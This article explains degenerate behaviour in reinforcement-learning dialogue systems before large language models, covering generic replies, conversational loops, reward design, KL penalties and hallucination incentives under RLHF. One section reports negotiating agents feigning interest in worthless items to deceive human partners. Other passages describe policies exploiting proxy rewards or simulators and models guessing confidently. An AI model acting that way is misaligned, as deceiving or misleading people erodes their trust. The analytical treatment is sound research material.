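# Degenerate behaviour in dialogue systems trained by reinforcement learning before large language models

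## How dialogue systems were trained by reward, and what counts as degenerate behaviour

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Between about 2016 and 2020, researchers trained many of these programs by reinforcement learning. The program holds thousands of practice conversations, a formula or a second program scores each one, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The score, called the reward, is a proxy for what the designers want, and it was often a poor one. Systems earned high rewards while they asked the same question repeatedly, exchanged the same two sentences endlessly, overloaded a simulated user with requests, drifted out of English or gave the same reply to everything. Such behaviours are collectively called degenerate.

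Large language models have since replaced most of these systems, but companies train today's assistants with rewards too, including one learned from human judgements. So it matters which of the old failures came from the reward, which came from something else, and whether the causes still exist.

### Chatbots and task-oriented systems

The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) sorts dialogue systems into two groups. Task-oriented systems complete a defined job, such as booking a flight, while chatbots only make conversation.

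A task-oriented system needs certain details to do its job, such as the date, the city and the number of people, and each detail is called a slot. Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016), in *BBQ-Networks*, built a system that books cinema tickets, and its design is typical. One module turns the user's sentence into a dialogue act, a short code for what the sentence does and which slot values it contains. A second module keeps a running record of those values. A third, the policy, picks the system's next dialogue act, and a fourth turns that act into English. The policy chooses among 39 acts. Some are greetings, thanks and confirmations, and the rest come in pairs, with one act to ask for a slot's value and one to state it. Such a policy can pick acts in a useless order or repeat the same act forever, but it cannot drift out of English because it only picks acts and doesn't write the sentences.

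Chatbots have no slots to fill and no task to complete. Their designers wanted people to keep talking, and some did. Gao and colleagues credit XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot, with more than 660 million users since its release in 2014. In the typical rewards their survey describes, a booking system is penalised for extra turns in a conversation and a chatbot is rewarded for them, although nobody wants a short or long conversation for its own sake.

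Most of the neural chatbots used a sequence-to-sequence network, a design that had first succeeded in machine translation. Its encoder turns the user's message into a list of numbers, and its decoder produces the reply one word at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the message and on the words already produced. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a message $x$, written $p(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its words.

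Vinyals and Le, in *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), trained a network of this kind on film subtitles and another on chats from an IT helpdesk. Given each sentence in the subtitles, the first network had to predict the next one. This is likelihood training, which adjusts the network to make the replies in a body of human dialogue as probable as possible. It needs a lot of dialogue but no score, and the dialogue can be messy. Consecutive subtitles may belong to the same character, so some of the "replies" were the same person continuing to speak.

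To produce a reply, the program searches for one to which the trained network assigns a high probability. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), describes the two usual methods. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search builds several replies at once and compares them as they grow. Both methods produce replies that people often give at that point in a conversation, and these are not always worth saying.

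Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, objected that likelihood training treats a conversation one turn at a time. It does not penalise a reply that ends the conversation, provided that people give that reply often enough. Li and colleagues wanted to train on what happens after a reply, so they turned to reinforcement learning, which researchers had long used for task-oriented systems.

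### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning treats a conversation as a series of choices. At each turn, the state is what has happened so far, and the system's action is its next utterance or dialogue act. A reward may follow. The policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022) state in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the aim is to find a policy with the highest possible total reward, on average, over the whole conversation. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less.

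In the cinema system, the state was a list of 268 numbers that recorded, among other things, the last act on each side, the slots filled and how many database entries still matched. The system gained 40 points for a booking that satisfied the user, and lost 10 for a failed conversation and 1 for every turn. Li and colleagues worked on a much less constrained problem. Their state was the last two turns and their action could be any sentence, so the set of actions was infinite. The policy was the sequence-to-sequence network, which already gave plausible replies because it had been trained on likelihood before reinforcement learning. They wrote the reward by hand, as a formula for good conversation.

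To change the policy they used a method called policy gradient. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $J$ for the average total reward. The direction in which to move the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward that followed the action and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average of the rewards so far. The gradient on the right is the change in the weights that would make the action more probable. Training scales this change by $(R - b)$, so an action that did better than the baseline becomes more likely and one that did worse becomes less likely. Subtracting $b$ makes the estimate less noisy. It does not bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one.

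Three properties of this formula can lead to degenerate behaviour. Its only description of a good conversation is $R$. The formula can strengthen only sentences that the policy already sometimes produces, and $R$ may depend on how the other side replied.

The average in the formula is taken over conversations, so the system needs someone to talk to. Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, write that a dialogue policy, unlike one for video games or Go, needs real people as its environment, which is expensive. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) also calls learning from scratch with real users impractical because of the number of samples required. Lipton and colleagues trained the cinema system for 400 rounds of 50 conversations each, 20,000 in all, and collected 398 conversations when they tested the results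 with real people.

So a program played the user. In the common "agenda-based" design described by Kwan and colleagues, this user simulator draws a random goal, which the system cannot see, and follows fixed rules to work through a stack of things to say. Other researchers trained a network on recorded dialogues to imitate users. Li and colleagues had no task to simulate, so they had two virtual agents talk to each other. Zhang and colleagues warn that a simulator's built-in assumptions can produce policies that do badly with real users, and Kwan and colleagues add that nobody has a clear way to measure how closely a simulator resembles a real user.

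### Rewards learned from human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same method with a different source of reward. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the change as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. Lambert (2025) sets out the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences among replies and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score on the reward model.

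In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the language model GPT-2. People read four continuations of a text and picked the best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach the model a style, such as positive sentiment, without anyone having to define it. But the learned reward is still "at best a proxy objective", in Lambert's words, and a policy can do well on it for the wrong reasons. RLHF is also now only one step in turning a language model into an assistant. Lambert places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

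Discussions of RLHF often refer to KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy $\pi$ and the original model $\rho$, it is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$ over the replies that $\pi$ produces. If the two models agree exactly, it is zero. If training has collapsed the policy onto a single reply, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3, when the original model gave that reply one time in ten, and about 13.8 when it gave it one time in a million. A policy that settles on a bizarre reply has therefore moved further from the original model than one that settles on a common reply. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this divergence from the reward, a deduction known as a KL penalty.

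### Degenerate behaviour and its four causes

A dialogue system shows degenerate behaviour when it settles into a narrow, repetitive or unintelligible way of talking that no user would want. An occasional bad reply does not count. The definition applies regardless of the system's score, because some degenerate systems had excellent scores and others had terrible ones.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) uses "degeneration" for a related problem, text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. It finds such text in the output of ordinary language models when the program searches for the most probable text. No reward is involved, so a looping chatbot is not, by itself, evidence that reinforcement learning is at fault. There are at least four possible causes, and each can be tested.

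Repetition may begin during likelihood training, before any reward is used. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) measured repetition in a language model trained only on likelihood. With greedy search, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Later work points to other causes as well. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the share of repetitive words in the training data has a large influence. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text recognition, treats degeneration as the joint product of the training objective, the patterns a network learns from its data and the search method. "Likelihood training" is used here as shorthand for all three.

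To tell whether reinforcement learning caused a behaviour, we can check whether the behaviour was there before that training began. Li and colleagues had two copies of a baseline chatbot, with no reward training, talk to each other, and within a few turns both were saying "See you later" over and over. They proposed reinforcement learning as the cure. But training by reward could make an inherited habit much more frequent, so it is safer to compare how often the behaviour occurs before and after training than to check only whether it was already there.

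Some degenerate behaviour arises because the reward is highest for bad conversation. If a designer rewards a chatbot only for the number of turns, the best policy is to never let the user finish, and better training only reaches that policy faster. In task-oriented systems, designers usually set the reward by hand from quantities such as task completion and number of turns, which Zhang and colleagues say cannot reliably evaluate how well a system performs. A behaviour belongs in this category if it raises the reward, and in particular if it scores higher than decent conversation would.

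Sometimes the reward is reasonable, but degenerate behaviour arises because the practice partner gives in too easily. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English over a few objects against a network that imitated human negotiators. Some agents learned to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked against the network. People more often walked away, even though they also got no points without a deal.

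Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on the training partner by changing the partner. They can have the policy talk to people, as Lewis and colleagues did, or to simulators other than the one it trained with, which is called cross-model evaluation. This test has to be combined with the reward test, because a behaviour that exploits a flaw in the simulator also raises the reward while that simulator is the partner. The fault lies in the reward if the behaviour raises it with every partner, and in the training partner if it does so only with that partner.

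**Failure of the optimisation.** The last possibility is that good conversation would have received the most reward, but training never found it. The cinema system is a clear example. Lipton and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward each action will lead to and favours the action with the highest estimate. A learner that explored at random went through thousands of conversations without one successful booking, so the 40 points for success never appeared in its data. It had only failures at minus 10, which differed only in how many turns they had wasted. Going by these rewards, a short failure would have looked like the best available outcome.

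Lipton and colleagues fixed this without changing the reward or the simulator. They wrote a crude rule-based program that completed a booking 18.3% of the time and put 100 of its conversations into the learner's memory. Without those conversations, none of the methods they compared succeeded even once. With them, a standard Q-learner ended with a success rate of about 27%, and their own method, which explored more where its estimates were uncertain, ended with about 50%. Even one successful conversation could be enough to start the learning. The fourth test is therefore to keep the reward and the partner the same, improve the exploration, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

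The cinema system's reward could also be called badly designed, since points for each correct slot would have let the learner learn from partial progress. The line between the second and fourth causes is therefore not sharp, but they differ in what the highest-scoring policy would do. In the cinema system, that policy would book tickets. A chatbot rewarded only for each turn would score highest by prolonging conversations to the point of being a nuisance, and better exploration would make it more of one.

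### A hard case: the negotiator that gives up what it never wanted

The bargaining agents of Lewis and colleagues are a good test of the definition because they bargained cleverly as well as repeating themselves. Two parties had to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the objects, which added up to 10 points. In one published dialogue, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered the ball in return for everything else. When the human refused, it asked for only the hats, and the human accepted. The agent finished with 10 points and the human with 6.

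Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this and describe them as deceit: the agent feigns interest in a worthless item so that it can concede it later. The description is a little generous for this dialogue, because an agent that opened with a greedy demand and then retreated would have produced the same words. If we accept the description, though, the habit probably did not come from likelihood training alone, since people in the training data were mostly honest. It also raises the reward and works on real people. On three of the four tests, it looks like a straightforward product of the reward.

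This tactic still isn't degenerate. The sentences are fluent and fit the situation, and some users might want the behaviour, since the person the agent bargains for might be delighted with it even if the other party resents it. Whether a machine should bargain this way is a real question, but it is a question about honesty. The four tests are for finding the cause of a behaviour, and we can't use them to decide whether it is degenerate.

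The repeated demand, by contrast, is degenerate, because it is narrow and nobody gets anything when the partner walks away. A third habit of the same agents is a borderline case. They would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such phrases usually came at the end of the human dialogues, so the network had learned that further argument rarely follows them. Each half of the message is good English, and the agent might in principle gain from the trick, but it is a fixed formula that makes the word "deal" meaningless.

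### When a failure or a remedy has carried over

A failure in older dialogue systems has carried over to assistants trained by RLHF only if its cause recurs there. Repetition in both a 2016 chatbot and a 2026 assistant is weak evidence of a shared cause, since four different causes can produce the same loop. A reward that is highest for bad conversation can recur, because a reward model still only approximates what people want. A defect peculiar to one rule-based user simulator cannot recur in training that uses no such simulator, however similar the resulting dialogues look. If a present-day model loops for the reasons *DharmaOCR* gives, the loop comes from likelihood training, not from a fault in the old rewards.

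A remedy counts as carried over only if later work demonstrably took it up; similar work by two groups is not enough. The KL penalty meets this standard because Ziegler and colleagues write that they follow two papers by Jaques and colleagues, from 2017 and 2019, in using a KL constraint, and the 2019 paper was about dialogue. The standard will miss some real influence, since researchers also pick up ideas from talks, shared code and colleagues, and do not always cite them.

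## Generic replies: why "I don't know" was the likeliest answer

Early neural chatbots gave the same few dull replies to almost any message. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a sequence-to-sequence network on film subtitles and found that four sentences made up 32% of its replies. Two of them began with "I don't know", and the other two were "Oh my god" and "I don't think that is a good idea". When asked its name, the network ranked "I don't know" first among the candidate replies, with "My name is Robert" well below it.

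The network that gave these generic replies was trained only to maximise likelihood, without reinforcement learning, and beam search chose its replies. Later, in 2016, Li, Monroe and colleagues tried to fix the problem with reinforcement learning, using a reward that penalised a list of dull phrases.

The network's habit was degenerate because the message made so little difference to the reply.

### How a reply with 3% of the probability wins every time

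Suppose people respond to some message with 100 different specific replies, each 0.9% of the time, for a total of 90%. Another 3% of the time they say "I don't know", and the remaining 7% consists of replies that are each rarer than 0.9%. Suppose too that a network has learned these probabilities perfectly.

A program that searches for the single most probable reply will return "I don't know", because 3% is more than 0.9%. It will do so every time, although people say something else 97% of the time. The next message will have different specific replies, but "I don't know" will fit that message too and may well be the most probable reply again. If the program instead drew replies at random, in proportion to their probability, it would say "I don't know" 3% of the time. The problem in this example comes from searching for the most probable reply, not from the network.

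The same arithmetic suggests why this kind of network did better at translation. If a French sentence has five good English translations that share 90% of the probability equally, each has 18%, far more than a stock phrase with 3%. Li and colleagues also noticed in their samples that the ordinary network answered simple messages such as "How are you doing?" sensibly, but gave stock phrases as messages became more complex. This fits the same explanation, because a greeting has only a few standard answers and each gets a larger share of the probability.

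### The mutual information objective

Li and colleagues proposed looking for the reply that the message makes much more probable than it usually is. Write $S$ for the message and $T$ for the reply. An ordinary search maximises $\log p(T \mid S)$, and theirs maximises

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

Here $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the expression penalises common replies. When $\lambda$ is 1, the expression measures how much knowing either the message or the reply raises the probability of the other, which is why the method is called maximum mutual information.

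To apply this to the example, we need a value of $p(T)$ for each reply. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 0.5% of all replies to all messages, and each specific reply makes up 0.01%. The first figure is close to the real one for the subtitles, where 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". The message then makes "I don't know" 6 times more probable than usual, and each specific reply 90 times more probable. The table gives the scores in natural logarithms and adds a garbled sentence that the network would almost never produce.

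| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability overall | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 3% | 0.5% | −3.5 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| A specific reply | 0.9% | 0.01% | −4.7 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| A garbled sentence | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% | −13.8 | −3.5 | 6.9 |

The system chooses the reply with the highest score in each column. At $\lambda = 0$, which is the ordinary search, it chooses "I don't know". The specific replies score higher once $\lambda$ passes about 0.31. At $\lambda = 1$ the garbled sentence scores highest, because its overall probability is so tiny that even a very small probability after this message gives it a high score.

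Li and colleagues still got some ungrammatical sentences, although in theory a $\lambda$ below 1 should have prevented them. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply, because those words largely determine the rest of the sentence and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late.

They also tried a version that runs in the other direction. By Bayes' theorem, the expression above ranks replies in the same order as

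$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)$$

The second term is the probability of the message given the reply, which a second network learned to estimate from the same data with messages and replies swapped. "I don't know" scores low on this term because, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* explains, it can follow almost any question, so it gives little clue to the question. The program could compute the term only for a finished reply, so it made a long list of candidates with an ordinary beam search and then reordered the list.

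Both versions used networks trained on likelihood and changed only how the program chose among replies, so any improvement had to come from replies to which the original network already gave some probability.

### What the new objective gained

Li and colleagues tested their methods on Twitter conversations and film dialogue. They used BLEU to score how much a reply's wording overlaps with what people wrote, and they measured variety by dividing the number of different word pairs by the total number of words produced. In the table below, "penalty" is the version with the penalty on early words, and "reordering" is the version with the second network.

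| Test data | Method | BLEU | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Ordinary beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Greedy search | 4.51 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | Penalty | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | Reordering | 5.22 | 0.270 |
| Films | Ordinary beam search | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
| Films | Penalty | 1.74 | 0.0660 |
| Films | Reordering | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

On the Twitter data, reordering made replies about two and a half times as varied. On the film data, the penalty made them nearly five times as varied, and reordering helped less. Li and colleagues attribute reordering's weaker result to the candidate lists, which were so dull on the film data that they gave the second network little variety to select from.

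Human judges also preferred the new replies, but by less than these ratios might suggest. Five judges compared each pair of outputs for 1,000 Twitter messages, and reordering beat ordinary beam search by an average of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The judges had instructions to prefer specific replies to generic ones, which favoured the new method. The test set also favoured it somewhat, because its designers had selected partly for interesting replies. In a separate rating without that instruction, the new replies averaged 3.84 out of 5, but the judges did not rate the older system's replies on this scale for comparison.

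Variety alone is a poor measure of quality. An older system, based on phrase-by-phrase statistical translation, scored 0.351 for variety in word pairs, well above anything in the table, but the judges still preferred reordering by 0.29. Some of the new replies were specific but made little sense. The mutual information candidates for "How old are you?" included "Long" as well as "Twenty-eight".

### Frequency, fit, training and search

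Researchers have offered several explanations for generic replies. The most obvious, that people often say "I don't know", can only be part of the answer. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (2018) calls this the intuitive account, and Li and colleagues accept it as a partial explanation. A program that merely reproduced the frequencies in the subtitles would use the phrase about once in 220 sentences, far too rarely to explain a network in which four stock sentences make up a third of the output.

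Another explanation is that a generic reply fits so many messages. *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (2017) compares dialogue with translation and reports evidence that dialogue systems produce such replies partly because a message is less closely tied to its reply than a sentence is to its translation. While the stock phrase's frequency explains its 3%, this looser connection explains why each competing reply gets only 0.9%.

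The search then always picks the generic reply, even if it is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. The greedy search in the table is good evidence for this. It searches less thoroughly for the most probable reply than a beam search with 200 candidates, but on Twitter it had both a higher BLEU score and more variety. Li and colleagues attribute the variety to search errors, since a program that misses the most probable reply sometimes finds a better one. They didn't want to rely on these errors, or on drawing replies at random, because they thought it better to find the right objective than to add noise to a wrong one.

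Training may still be part of the cause. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) describes a test that works without any search. For each prompt, it compares the probability the network gives to "I don't know" with the probability it gives to the reply it was trained on. Reasonable baseline networks gave "I don't know" the higher probability most of the time. After the experimenters adjusted the training settings, this happened for less than 5% of prompts.

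That large change shows that "I don't know" did not have to be so dominant. The test is weaker evidence that the original networks had learned badly. Even a perfect network would fail it on the message in the worked example, because it would give "I don't know" more probability than whichever specific reply was in the data. The test also uses replies from the training data, so a network could do well partly by memorising them.

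Other researchers changed the training. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* traces the problem to the loss function, the quantity that likelihood training minimises, and adds a term that pushes common replies below more appropriate ones. In its case studies, the common replies move down the ranking. Unlike reordering, this approach doesn't require time to train a second network that works in reverse, a drawback that *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out.

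How much the network and the search each contributed is debatable and probably differed between systems. All of these causes were present before anyone introduced a reward.

### From too many "I don't know"s to too few

The mutual information score favours replies that are specific to the question, whether or not they are true. In 2015, "Twenty-eight" therefore counted as a better answer to "How old are you?" than "I don't know", although a chatbot has no age. This mattered little for small talk, but people now consult assistants for facts. Many assistants guess when they don't have the answer, even though "I don't know" is often the best reply.

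Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals to answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%. The rate is therefore roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, and does not measure how much it knows.

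The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives high rates for November 2025: 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 64% for xAI's Grok 4. Some models have since improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a rate of 51%, against 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the version of the test launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not closely comparable with the older ones, but the fall from 88% to 4% among Google's models is far too large for that change to explain.

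The firm also publishes a net score, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. A 2015 chatbot that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero. The Decoder reports that only four of the 40 models tested in November 2025 scored higher.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame part of the guessing on how developers grade their models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar argument when it launched its own test, adding that such grading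 also gives companies an incentive to build models that guess.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the average gain from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ set at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The proposal is to score the established tests this way, because a few separate honesty tests would have little influence compared with the many tests that reward guessing.

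The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not that the tests made the models guess, since a test changes a model only if developers train on something similar or use its results to choose between models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training also rewards guessing more directly, because reward models tend to score fluent, confident answers higher than admissions of uncertainty. However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reduced hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points while its hallucination rate fell by 41, so a developer can teach a model to guess less without making it worse at answering.

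Likelihood training also contributes to the guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that, after this training alone, a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear just once, we should expect false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

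The same method of training led to too many "I don't know"s in one decade and too few in the next, perhaps partly because programs now choose replies differently. The three different dates given for one question suggest that the program was drawing its answers at random, and such a program says "I don't know" only in proportion to the probability the network assigns it. A search for the most likely reply could have settled on "I don't know" even if its probability was small, because the alternatives were spread over 365 dates.

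Guessing resembles the cases where bad conversation earns the highest score, but it is not degenerate behaviour in the sense used here, because the guesses are varied, intelligible and often detailed. Refusing to answer can also go too far. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical results that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A chatbot that always says "I don't know" avoids every error by giving up the full range of valid replies.

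### Sameness after training on human feedback

When people complain that an assistant's replies are all alike, they may mean that it uses one formula for every prompt or that it gives nearly the same reply each time a prompt is repeated. The subtitle network had the first fault. Current assistants have a mild version of it, such as the overuse of "Certainly" as an opening word, which Kalai and colleagues mention. They think a single test could easily fix this, because dropping the word barely lowers a model's scores on other tests.

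Lack of variety in replies to a single prompt needs a different measurement. The word-pair measure pools replies to many different messages, so it would not detect an assistant that always tells the same good joke about cats and the same good joke about dogs. Li and colleagues wanted one good reply to each message and were not trying to prevent this repetition. Their kind of search returns the same reply whenever the message is the same.

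RLHF can reduce variety on a single prompt, and the mathematics shows how. Let $\rho$ be the original model, $r$ the score from the reward model and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that does best overall gives each reply a probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the 100 specific replies are now 100 jokes, each with a probability of 0.9% in the original model, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point above every other reply. That joke's probability rises to about 6% if $\beta$ is 0.5 and to more than 99% if $\beta$ is 0.1. Without any penalty, the best policy produces only that joke, however small its advantage in score.

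Sampling replies at random would have fixed the chatbot in the earlier example, because 97% of its probability was on replies other than the most likely one. But sampling does little for a policy that puts 99% of its probability on one joke. That policy has to be fixed during training, by weakening the reward, increasing the penalty, or rewarding variety directly.

Both failures come from choosing the highest-scoring reply over others that score almost as high, but the scores are different. "I don't know" scored highest because it was fairly probable after every message. The joke scored highest because a reward model rated it above other replies to one prompt, and a different prompt would have a different top reply. One reply could still come out on top for every prompt if a reward model gave it a high score regardless of the prompt, as happened with some dialogue policies trained against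 a learned evaluator.

Only the KL penalty still favours probable replies, because it is smaller for a policy that settles on a common reply. With the probabilities from the first example, the penalty is $3.5\beta$ for always saying "I don't know" and $4.7\beta$ for always giving one specific reply. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, "I don't know" has an advantage of 0.12 points, which a reward model could easily cancel by scoring the specific reply a little higher.

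## Hand-written conversation rewards and repetitive loops

Choosing replies by mutual information made a chatbot's individual replies less dull, but it did not keep a conversation going. In 2016, Li and colleagues let two copies of such a chatbot talk to each other. By the fourth turn, one had said "I don't know what you are talking about". The other replied "You don't know what you are saying", and they repeated these two sentences from then on. Each sentence is a natural reply to the other, so choosing replies without considering later turns does not prevent the loop. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a reward for good conversation and trained the chatbot to maximise it over several turns.

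### The three terms of the reward

The network first learned from about 80 million pairs of film subtitles, with the previous two turns as input. A round of reinforcement learning then used the mutual information score as the reward, so that the policy would not start out by saying "I don't know" to everything. Finally, two copies of the policy talked to each other and received the hand-written reward after each turn. To get opening messages that were easy to respond to, Li and colleagues started with 10 million subtitles and kept the 800,000 least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about".

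Write $a$ for the new turn, $p_i$ for the same speaker's previous turn and $q_i$ for the partner's turn in between. The first term of the reward, ease of answering, is

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $S$ is a list of $N_S = 8$ dull phrases, such as "I have no idea", and $N_s$ is the number of words in phrase $s$. The probabilities come from the original likelihood-trained network. The term is high when a dull reply to $a$ is improbable, so it penalises a dull turn only if that turn makes a dull reply likely.

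The second term, information flow, discourages an agent from repeating itself:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_a)$$

The encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers $h$, and the cosine measures how similar two of these lists are. An exact repetition has a cosine of 1 and gets a reward of 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.7, and a cosine of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

An agent could do well on information flow by changing the subject at every turn, or by talking nonsense. The third term, semantic coherence, is meant to prevent this. It is the mutual information score again, averaged over the number of words:

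$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{backward}}(q_i \mid a)$$

The total reward for a turn is $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$. Li and colleagues started with practice conversations of two turns and gradually lengthened them to at most five. The policy generated five candidate replies at each turn, so a five-turn conversation had 3,125 possible paths, and exploring further ahead was impractical.

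### Longer conversations, by a measure close to the reward

Li and colleagues tested the result by starting simulated conversations from 1,000 messages and counting the turns. They also measured the variety of word pairs and, on a separate sample, overlap with human-written text (BLEU).

| Model | Average simulated turns | Variety of word pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 2.68 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
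| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The increase in length is weaker evidence of better conversation than it looks. The program ended a conversation when an agent used one of eight dull phrases, or when two successive turns by the same agent shared more than 80% of their words. The reward already discouraged both similarity between successive turns and turns that led to dull phrases, so the rise from 3.40 to 4.48 turns is mainly evidence that training raised the reward. A chatbot could also have scored well on length while using dull phrases that were not among the eight.

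The human judgements are more independent, because the judges did not use the list of phrases. On single replies, they preferred the new model to the mutual information model 40% of the time and the reverse 36% of the time, which is nearly even. They found the new model's replies easier to answer 52% of the time, against 23% for the mutual information model's. On 200 whole conversations of five turns each, the new model won 72% and lost 12%. That large a margin is good evidence that the reward improved conversations of about that length.

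Still, training mostly postponed the loops. Li and colleagues describe the new model's conversations as lasting longer before they fall into "conversational black holes". In both of the sample conversations they print for this model, an agent says "I don't know what you are talking about", at the fifth turn in one and the seventh in the other.

### A loop that the repetition term misses

Li and colleagues also print a conversation with a longer loop. One agent asks "What's your name?", and the agents then repeat three lines in order: "Daniel", "How old are you?" and "Twelve. What's your name?". Because two agents take turns saying three lines, each line changes speaker every round. An agent that asks "How old are you?" therefore says the other two lines before asking it again.

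The information flow term compares a turn only with the same agent's previous turn, and in this loop those two turns never share a word. The term penalises loops of one line, such as "See you later", or two lines, because each agent says the same thing every time it speaks, but it doesn't penalise loops of three or more different lines. The semantic coherence term doesn't discourage the loop either, because each answer fits its question and makes the question easy to guess.

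Li and colleagues attribute the loop to the short history that the policy receives. The policy's only input is the last two turns, beam search always gives the same reply to the same input, and both agents use the same network. So once any pair of successive turns recurs, everything that followed it the first time must follow again, forever. Here the pair is "Daniel" and "How old are you?", which occurs at turns two and three and again at turns five and six.

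Comparing each turn with the whole conversation would not have been enough to train this loop away, because practice conversations had at most five turns and no agent in this loop repeats one of its own lines in full until the eighth turn. The tests would also have missed it, since the judges read only five turns. The program that measured length cut every conversation off before the eighth turn, partly to avoid circular dialogues, so it would have counted this loop as one of the longest conversations.

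We can't tell how far reinforcement learning caused such loops, because Li and colleagues do not report how often the loops occurred before and after training. The chatbot was already looping before it was trained with the reward. The reward penalised only the shortest loops, so training may have replaced them with longer ones.

### Closing questions and changes of subject

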